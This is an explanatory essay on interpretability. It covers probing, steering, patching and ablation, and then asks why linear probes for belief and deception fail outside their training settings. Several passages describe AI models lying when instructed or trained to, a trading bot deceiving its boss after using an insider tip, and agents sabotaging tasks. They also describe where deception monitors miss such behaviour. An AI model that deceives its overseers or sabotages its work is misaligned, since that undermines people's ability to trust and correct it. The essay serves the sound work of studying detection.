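The motor cortex provides a clear example of activity that an experimenter can decode but a receiver cannot. It drives movement, but it is also active while an animal holds still and prepares to move. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues explain in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014) why this preparatory activity doesn't move the muscles too early.

Imagine a muscle that responds to the sum of the firing rates of two neurons and contracts when the sum rises above 20.

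| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach left | 15 | 5 | 20 | +10 |
| Preparing to reach right | 5 | 15 | 20 | −10 |
| Moving | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

A probe that subtracts one rate from the other can decode which way the animal is about to reach, but the muscle receives a total of 20 in both cases and stays still. Kaufman and colleagues call patterns that cancel out output-null and patterns that change the output output-potent. Here the direction (1, −1) is output-null and (1, 1) is output-potent. The gradient of the sum is (1, 1), so the formula for local effects gives the direction (1, −1) an effect of 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

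The researchers used recordings from monkeys to estimate how the activity of many neurons combines to drive the muscles. When they applied this estimate to the period of preparation before movement, most of the changes in activity cancelled out. They found evidence of the same cancellation between two areas of the cortex, with preparatory activity in the premotor area having a reduced effect on the primary motor area.

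A pattern is output-null only for a particular receiver. Another group of neurons that computed the difference of the two rates instead of their sum would receive the plan in full. The preparatory activity also seems to set up the movement that follows. So an observer can't conclude that the system doesn't use a state just because that state has no immediate effect on the output.

### Properties that a task does not need

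Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network's states contain a property that is useless for its task. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers.

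They trained several small networks on about 70,000 of these pairs, and the same kinds of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. In one recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%.

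Part of the explanation is that the networks' initial word representations came from earlier training on other text and already distinguished many past and present forms. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained the recurrent network on the full set of ordinary pairs with random initial word representations, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random representations, removing the need for tense made little difference to the probe's accuracy. On training sets of equal size, it scored 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after ordinary training.

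They also designed a task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. In half of the strings, chosen at random, they inserted a c somewhere after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect from the network's state whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information but did the task just as well. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks carry information they don't need. If so, a large language model has enough capacity to carry a lot of it.

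These experiments show that a successful probe doesn't establish use, but they can't show which decodable properties a given network ignores.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from BERT's states and checking how well BERT could still predict words. The deletion starts with a linear probe for the property. Each direction v that the probe uses, scaled to length one, is then projected out of the state:

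h′ = h − (v · h) v

For the state (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction gives the new state (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose projection is zero. The researchers then train another probe on the edited states, remove its directions, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Such an edit can do damage just by removing a large part of the state, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. Before any edit, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly there, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

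| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
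| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm done by removal (p = 0.87), although six is a small sample for such a test.

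The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the edit removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each state, and the random edit did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. With the 12 part-of-speech tags restored, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the missing tags could account for the damage. With grammatical relations restored, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the edit had also deleted other information.

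The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on whether the words are hidden from the model. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end reduced it to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. So BERT appears to use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word, and not at all at its last layer when it can see the word. Earlier layers may use them in either case.

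The method removes only what linear probes can find, so it would not remove information about whether signals s and c agree.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* found a similar mismatch in four image classifiers. A unit's importance to linear probes was only weakly related to the damage done by ablating it. Units that responded very selectively to one category were often dispensable. A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the damage better, so the probes were still of some use as a guide.

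### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Several 2026 papers compare the direction that best detects a property with the one that best changes the model's behaviour. The two can differ. Suppose a state contains the same signal twice, as (e, e), and the rest of the network uses only the first number. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all detect e perfectly, but pushing the state along (0, 1) changes only the second number, so it has no effect on the model's behaviour.

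*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Gemma 2-2B with questions about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from the fifth layer on, a linear probe on its states separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with no ranking errors.

Two directions were built from the model's final weights, one for detecting invented names and one for producing a refusal. The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detector direction, the average state for invented names minus the average for real ones, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second direction to the state made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers.

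But "failed control" is too strong for the paper's results. Adding the detection direction built from the final weights reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered the real questions. Galeone and colleagues also turned this direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, that raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of the 55 real questions. Their preliminary test of different angles used only 20 invented names, too few to show that 15 degrees was better than zero.

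They also describe a case in which the same direction can both detect and control a behaviour. Gemma normally wraps data in formatting marks that a program would have to strip out. One direction distinguishes states that lead to these marks from states that don't, and adding it at sufficient strength eliminates the marks in every test. None of 100 random directions did so. But detection and control agree here because the same vector is used for both. When the researchers derived a detector from the model's states instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. They conclude that the angle between a detector and a steering direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer.

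*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of this. The researchers wanted to make a model's answers about climate policy give more emphasis to a chosen value, such as social justice. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the probe directions for four values were almost perpendicular to directions taken from contrasting prompts, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09. The paper calls the probe directions "causally inert". But the researchers measured steering in a smaller Llama model, using a net effect: how often judges saw more emphasis on the chosen value, minus how often they saw more emphasis on the others. The net effect was 5.8 percentage points for the probe directions and 5.9 for the contrast directions. The contrast directions did better, at 14.0, only after a correction for the overlap between values.

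Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore steer the network's output about equally well. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for many directions that detect a property and many that affect the output.

### Noise matters to a probe

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) proposes that the best detector and the best steering direction tend to differ because a probe has to separate examples that also vary for other reasons. The probe therefore gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot within each class. Steering doesn't need to separate examples, so it can use those numbers.

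Suppose the average state for texts with some property differs from the average for texts without it by Δμ = (2, 1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The best linear probe weights each number by its difference divided by its variance. This gives weights of (0.5, 4), so the probe relies mostly on the second number. Along this direction, the class averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.2 along Δμ. But if later layers mainly use the first number, Δμ is the better direction for steering.

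Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for the variation within classes, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights and two properties, truthfulness and positive sentiment. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each one so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

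In all six combinations of model and property, the best steering direction was nearer to Δμ than the best probe was. The same pattern held in 59 of 60 cases across ten depths. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, but for sentiment it had 99% to 111% of the effect of Δμ. A direction between the best probe and Δμ steered better than either, with 27% to 56% more effect than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

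In two of the three models, the probe direction was also nearly as effective as Δμ for a third property, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer more often. Among the wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, the probe direction raised the share of refusals by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for Δμ. In Llama, the probe direction raised it by 32 points and Δμ by 44.

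Sadeghi and Becker also translated directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, a translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. A translated Δμ kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the translated probe in 11 of 12 cases. Models may therefore resemble each other more in what an observer can decode from them than in how they respond to steering, although some of the loss could come from the map.

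### What decides the effect of a push

A direction can have a weak effect for several reasons. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate three of them. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other token. Let Jv be the list of changes that a small push along v makes in the tokens' scores. To a first approximation, the change in the concept's total probability is

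σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where σ is a standard deviation, corr is a correlation, and both weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, measures how much room the context leaves for the concept. The third, alignment, measures whether the affected tokens are the right ones.

If "green" is the only token for the concept, and each unit of the push raises its score by one unit and changes no other score, the correlation is 1. When "green" has a probability of 50%, both standard deviations are 0.5, so its probability rises at a rate of 0.25. When the context makes "green" unlikely, with a probability of 1%, both are about 0.1, so the same push raises its probability at a rate of only 0.01, about 25 times more slowly.

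Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models responded mainly to pushes along the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the stream's dimensions, and those directions changed with the context. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept, which is another way one direction can have different effects.

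A linear probe is trained only to predict labels correctly, so it can rely on directions outside the few that later layers respond to. On average, probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, while Δμ vectors had 90% more. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", which can use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity for a given concept. These detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but their steering scores were better by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

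Most of what an ordinary probe detects is also present in directions that affect the model's output. A causal probe, which reads only those directions, is slightly less accurate because some of the evidence for a concept lies elsewhere in the state. Even a causal probe shows only that the model responds when an experimenter alters its state along a direction, and not whether the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

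### Waking a dormant pathway

Many researchers test whether a model uses information by patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. Subspace patching copies only the part of the state that lies along one or a few chosen directions. If this makes the second run produce the first run's answer, the model seems to store the relevant information along those directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how this can go wrong. In a simplified version of their example, a network must output its input x, which is +1 or −1. Its internal state is (x, x, 0), and its output is the first number plus twice the third. The second number carries information about x but does not affect the output. Changing the third would change the output, but it is always zero.

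An experimenter now patches along the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines the unread number with the dormant one.

| Run | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| x = +1 | (1, 1, 0) | +1 |
| x = −1, patched from the run with x = +1 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

The patch adds (0, 1, 1), the difference between the two runs along the chosen direction, to the state. The output flips completely. A probe along this direction would also decode x perfectly, so the direction passes both tests. In normal operation, however, the network uses the first number, which the patch doesn't change. The patch works because it uses the difference in the unread number to change the dormant one, which activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

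As a check, Makelov and colleagues proposed removing the unread part of the direction and patching again. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 1). Both runs have a zero in the third place, so the patch no longer does anything. They found a direction that behaved like this in an MLP layer of the language model GPT-2, when the model was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Much of the patch's effect disappeared once they removed the part that later layers couldn't read.

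Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, since some natural and correct explanations also meet it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

The geometry of an MLP gives some support to the complaint about breadth. If an MLP has four neurons for every number in the stream, at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space do not affect what it writes. Almost any direction an observer picks will therefore have a large unread part, even that of a single neuron the model plainly relies on. In the motor example, neuron 1 by itself is half output-potent and half output-null, yet it helps to drive the muscle. An unread part is thus a reason to check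 a result, but not enough to reject it.

The example with three numbers stands whatever the outcome of that dispute. It shows that a patch can succeed by creating a state that never occurs naturally, such as (−1, 0, 1). Researchers can guard against this by comparing patched states with ordinary ones and by ablating the pathway that they believe the model uses. (How many different algorithms a flexible search for directions can fit to one network is a further problem.)

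### Removing transistors from a known chip

Researchers who experiment on a brain or a language model have no known right answer to check their results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

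A little under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and about as many were necessary for all three. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. The chip's transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and one game may depend on an operation that the other two happen not to need when they start. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is therefore not specialized for Donkey Kong, although the reasoning used in many studies of brain damage would imply that it is.

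Removing transistors correctly showed which ones each game needed. But naming a transistor after the behaviour that stopped is the same mistake as calling signal s "about to say yes". To label the transistor better, one would work out what its circuit computes, then predict which programs would fail without it.

Ablation can also miss a component that the network does use. If two components each hold a copy of a signal, and a third responds whenever either copy is present, removing one copy changes nothing. An observer would have to remove both at once to discover that the third component depends on the signal, and a network with thousands of components has too many combinations to test them all.

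## Why do probes for belief and deception fail on new cases?

The probes in earlier sections predicted properties that an observer could check independently, such as a word's part of speech or the disc on a square. A probe for belief is harder to train, because observers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and that is what they want the probe to detect. Usually they only have a list of sentences labeled true or false.

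### Four properties with the same labels

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a system to have a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. Even in this fairly modest sense, whether a model believes a sentence can differ from whether the sentence is true, whether a typical speaker would say it, and whether the prompt asks for it.

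| Used in | Sentence | Prompt | True? | Model believes it? | Typical speaker would say it? | Prompt asks for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Paris is in France" | Answer truthfully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | "Paris is in Spain" | Answer truthfully | No | No | No | No |
| Later | "Bulls hate the colour red" | Say what most people think | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later | "Ms Ortiz is the mayor" | Give a wrong answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |

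In the last row, suppose Ms Ortiz took office after the model's training data ended, so the model takes her predecessor to be the mayor.

A probe trained on thousands of sentences like the first two can get a perfect score by tracking any of the four properties. On the last two sentences, a probe for belief should output "no" both times. A probe that tracks truth gets the sentence about the mayor wrong, one that tracks the prompt gets the sentence about bulls wrong, and one that tracks typical speech gets both wrong. Adding sentences like the one about bulls to the training data would rule out the prompt and typical speech, but not truth. To rule out truth, the observer needs sentences that the model is sincerely mistaken about, and has to know that the model is mistaken about them. This is harder than ruling out other shortcuts in probe data, where the observer can at least check the labels.

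Researchers usually infer the model's belief from another conversation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if the experimenter instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. Every such lie comes with an instruction to deceive, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction.

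Even a perfect detector can have the wrong label. In the small Gemma model that made up answers about "Norlandia", internal states separated invented things from real ones without error. But Galeone and colleagues also found an attention head that separated obscure real things from well-known ones almost perfectly. They conclude that the signal tracks how familiar a thing is to the model, so "unfamiliar" may be a better label than "doesn't exist". The data also didn't single out one direction, since their two detectors were both nearly perfect but almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11.

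### The search for a truth direction

One way to avoid the labelling problem would be to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that behaves as truth should. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's state for both. From each state they subtracted the average for its group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word "Yes". They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, using the loss

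loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that outputs two probabilities near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method therefore seemed to detect which answer the model internally represented as true, rather than which answer it was about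 to output.

The argument for the method was that few properties other than truth would satisfy the two conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. For example, suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of a question a probability of one and the "No" version zero when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss are then zero.

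The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy fell to 50%. Many of its runs instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler unsupervised methods also sorted the prompts by that word.

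In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label for the direction the methods found, which might only record whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer.

In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. In almost half of its runs, Burns's method predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answers.

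Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the models' states still contained the information about the reviews. Without labels, the methods found whichever property was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same problem, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each person's beliefs may be consistent too. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and they argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

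### Probes trained on instructed lies

Later researchers mostly went back to training probes on labeled data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the states of models they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes this kind of data as standard. The same statement appears once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one, so a probe can't use the statement's wording to tell the two cases apart.

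Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes where nobody had told the model to lie. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can make a trade using an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. They reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. But Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2% (*Did you lie?*, 2026).

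Even the corrected figure would be useful if deception were common, but if deception were rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. For example, if 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 15 would be correct.

These probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Liars' Bench, that includes lies induced by a prompt and lies learned through extra training. In many of its settings, detectors of this type had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies.) *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors fail particularly often when nothing in the transcript shows that the model is lying. It also cites a finding that some linear probes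 confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity.

An overall score can hide failures like these. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) scored a detector by the chance that it ranks a deceptive reply above a truthful one. The detector scored 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. But most of the deceptive replies in the test came from instructions to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies from the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 from the larger, were spontaneous. Depending on the model and the version of the detector, the score was between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception alone, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive.

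*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that another family of probes detected when a model was working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not the model went on to say anything false. The paper suggests using these probes to monitor intent, but a prompt that asks for deception doesn't by itself show that the model intends to deceive.

### Which examples show strategic deception?

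Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of trustworthy examples of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect deceives birds without trying to make them believe anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what the opponent is likely to believe. Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

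Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In one example from the honesty test MASK, the model plays a secret agent who has to reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

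Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they later told it to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the characters from MASK, but it rarely stopped saying it was Qwen. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be training a probe on a sincere mistake. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer its beliefs from its actions. This is harder with a language model because its goals are usually uncertain too.

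Researchers have also considered taking labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. This gives clear positive examples, but deception that the model doesn't write down gets labeled honest. A detector could then get a perfect score on these labels while missing the unwritten deception that people want to read internal states to find.

Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning more carefully, training 13 models to have a secret, reason about it openly before answering, and deny it in the answer. Some of the models believe that the user is a woman. Such a model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing anything about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation shows that the belief affects more than the denial. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers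 had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a lie detector may be right not to flag those models' statements.

Probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that came from prompts, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models. The best of these detectors was a new probe that reads the model's state after the model is asked whether it lied. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only secrets that showed up in that reasoning. They conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other methods.

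### Separating the columns

Researchers can investigate what a probe has learned by testing it on cases where the properties it might be detecting would produce different results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this by having three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the sun goes round the earth. Each model also answered the same questions in the role of an ordinary assistant. If false answers always follow the character's prompt and true answers always follow the assistant's, a probe can tell them apart just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on true and false answers that both followed the character's prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes failed this test.

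Three further tests looked for the reasons:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. The false answer is then the more probable continuation.
- **The character's belief:** The prompt says, for example, that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without asking the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The researchers then compare "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

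Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that went against instructions. This probe passed all three and separated true from false answers better than the earlier probes when the models were playing characters. Since it was also linear, the training data seem to have mattered more than its design.

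These tests don't separate belief from truth. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's consistent answers as an ordinary assistant, so a claim that the earth is flat counts as a lie even if the model is only playing a flat-earther. They also discard every question that the assistant gets wrong. A probe that detects only truth could therefore pass all of their tests, and would fail only where belief and truth differ, as in the sentence about the mayor. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to assume every user is a woman do provide such cases, since the belief is false for some users.

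### Where probes work well

An observer can sometimes catch bad behaviour without knowing what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes for falsehood to monitor AI agents that sabotaged their assigned tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. It also outperformed the agent's self-monitoring and self-reports. With the largest Qwen model, the lead over the separate monitor was 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes' lead was smaller on a measure that averages over all possible thresholds.

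The choice of threshold also matters a lot in *AgentDecept* (2026). A probe for falsified results ranked a deceptive transcript above a neutral one 97.9% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's internal states as that model processed transcripts produced by a Gemini model, so it could only have detected signs of falsification visible in the transcripts, not Gemini's beliefs. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to find falsified results.

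Labels are easier to get for other safety tasks. Smith and colleagues cite work on probes that flag high-stakes conversations, and on reusing a model's internal states so that misuse filters need less computation. People can usually judge from the text whether a conversation is high-stakes or a request is harmful, so they can label new examples without first working out what the model believes. The training data still have to be varied. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* failed after trivial changes of style when all the training examples were in a neutral style, but adding examples in four more styles was enough to make them work in styles absent from the training data.

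### Three explanations of failure

When a probe fails in a new setting, the threshold is the first thing to check. If all of the probe's scores have shifted, its balanced accuracy can fall to 0.5 even though it still ranks lies above honest replies. If the ranking has failed too, the probe may have learned the wrong property, the network may encode the right property differently in the new setting, or there may be no single property to find.

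If the probe learned the wrong property, it should follow that property wherever it differs from the intended one. A score well below chance suggests this, because a probe that detected nothing relevant would score about 50%. *The Geometry of Lies* notes that probes can go from nearly perfect to below chance. A better test is to train a new probe on examples from the original setting that separate the two properties. If the new probe works in the new setting without training on any examples from it, the first probe's training data were at fault. The improved probe from von Klinski and colleagues comes close to passing this test, so learning the wrong property is a good explanation for many failures with role-play.

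A reversed code can also produce a score below chance. In Othello-GPT, a probe trained on the colours of discs at odd-numbered moves gave the opposite answers at even-numbered ones. Something similar may happen with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues' finding that models represent truth differently in different contexts, and Lampinen and colleagues' finding that these representations can change greatly during a conversation. If the code has changed, a probe trained in the new setting should succeed along a different direction, but it could also do so by finding a new shortcut. To test this, an experimenter could insert the new setting's signal for "false" while the model processes a true sentence, and check whether the model then treats the sentence as false, for example by correcting it or avoiding conclusions that depend on it. If it does, and the original signal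 has the same effects in the original setting, there is a good case that both signals encode the same property.

Lies may also have no single property in common. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack, but may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal state representing that kind of attack. A model that lies by reflex and one that lies according to a plan may also have little in common internally. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites evidence from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that different types of deception can be represented differently in a model, though some representations overlap heavily. If lies have no common property, separate probes should work on separate kinds of lie, and a probe trained on many kinds should do no better than chance on a kind left out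 of its training. Inserting the signal for one kind should also not produce the effects of another.

The low scores on the 13 trained models could have any of these causes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that training can also alter what a detector reads. Researchers can check in advance whether a probe has learned the wrong property by testing it on ordinary facts and on prompts where the candidate properties would give different results. They need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to detect whether the model encodes the property differently there, or whether the old and new kinds of lie have no property in common.

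## Can several readings fit the same system equally well?

Looking for better training examples for a lie detector makes sense only if the network's states have a definite meaning for the detector to get right. Researchers usually assume that they do, and that anyone who understood the network completely would know what that meaning is. Complete understanding would include knowing every weight, the state that every input produces, and the result of every possible intervention. Some philosophers argue that even this would leave open several readings, or ways for an observer to assign meanings to the states, and recent experiments give them some support.

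### A gate that computes both AND and OR

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each ranging from 0 to 10 volts. A voltage is low if below 2.5, medium if between 2.5 and 5, and high if above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the gate as computing with 0s and 1s, an observer has to decide which voltages count as 1.

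| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. In the row for low and high, if only high counts as 1, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is 0, which matches AND. If medium counts as 1 too, the inputs are still 0 and 1 but the output is 1, which matches OR. In the row for medium and high, the first grouping gives inputs of 0 and 1 and an output of 0, and the second gives inputs of 1 and 1 and an output of 1. The other rows work the same way, so the third column describes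 an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate.

The two readings agree about every voltage, and nothing in the table favours either. They group the medium voltages differently, so the ambiguity is more than a reversal of a signal's sign, which would only rename the same two groups.

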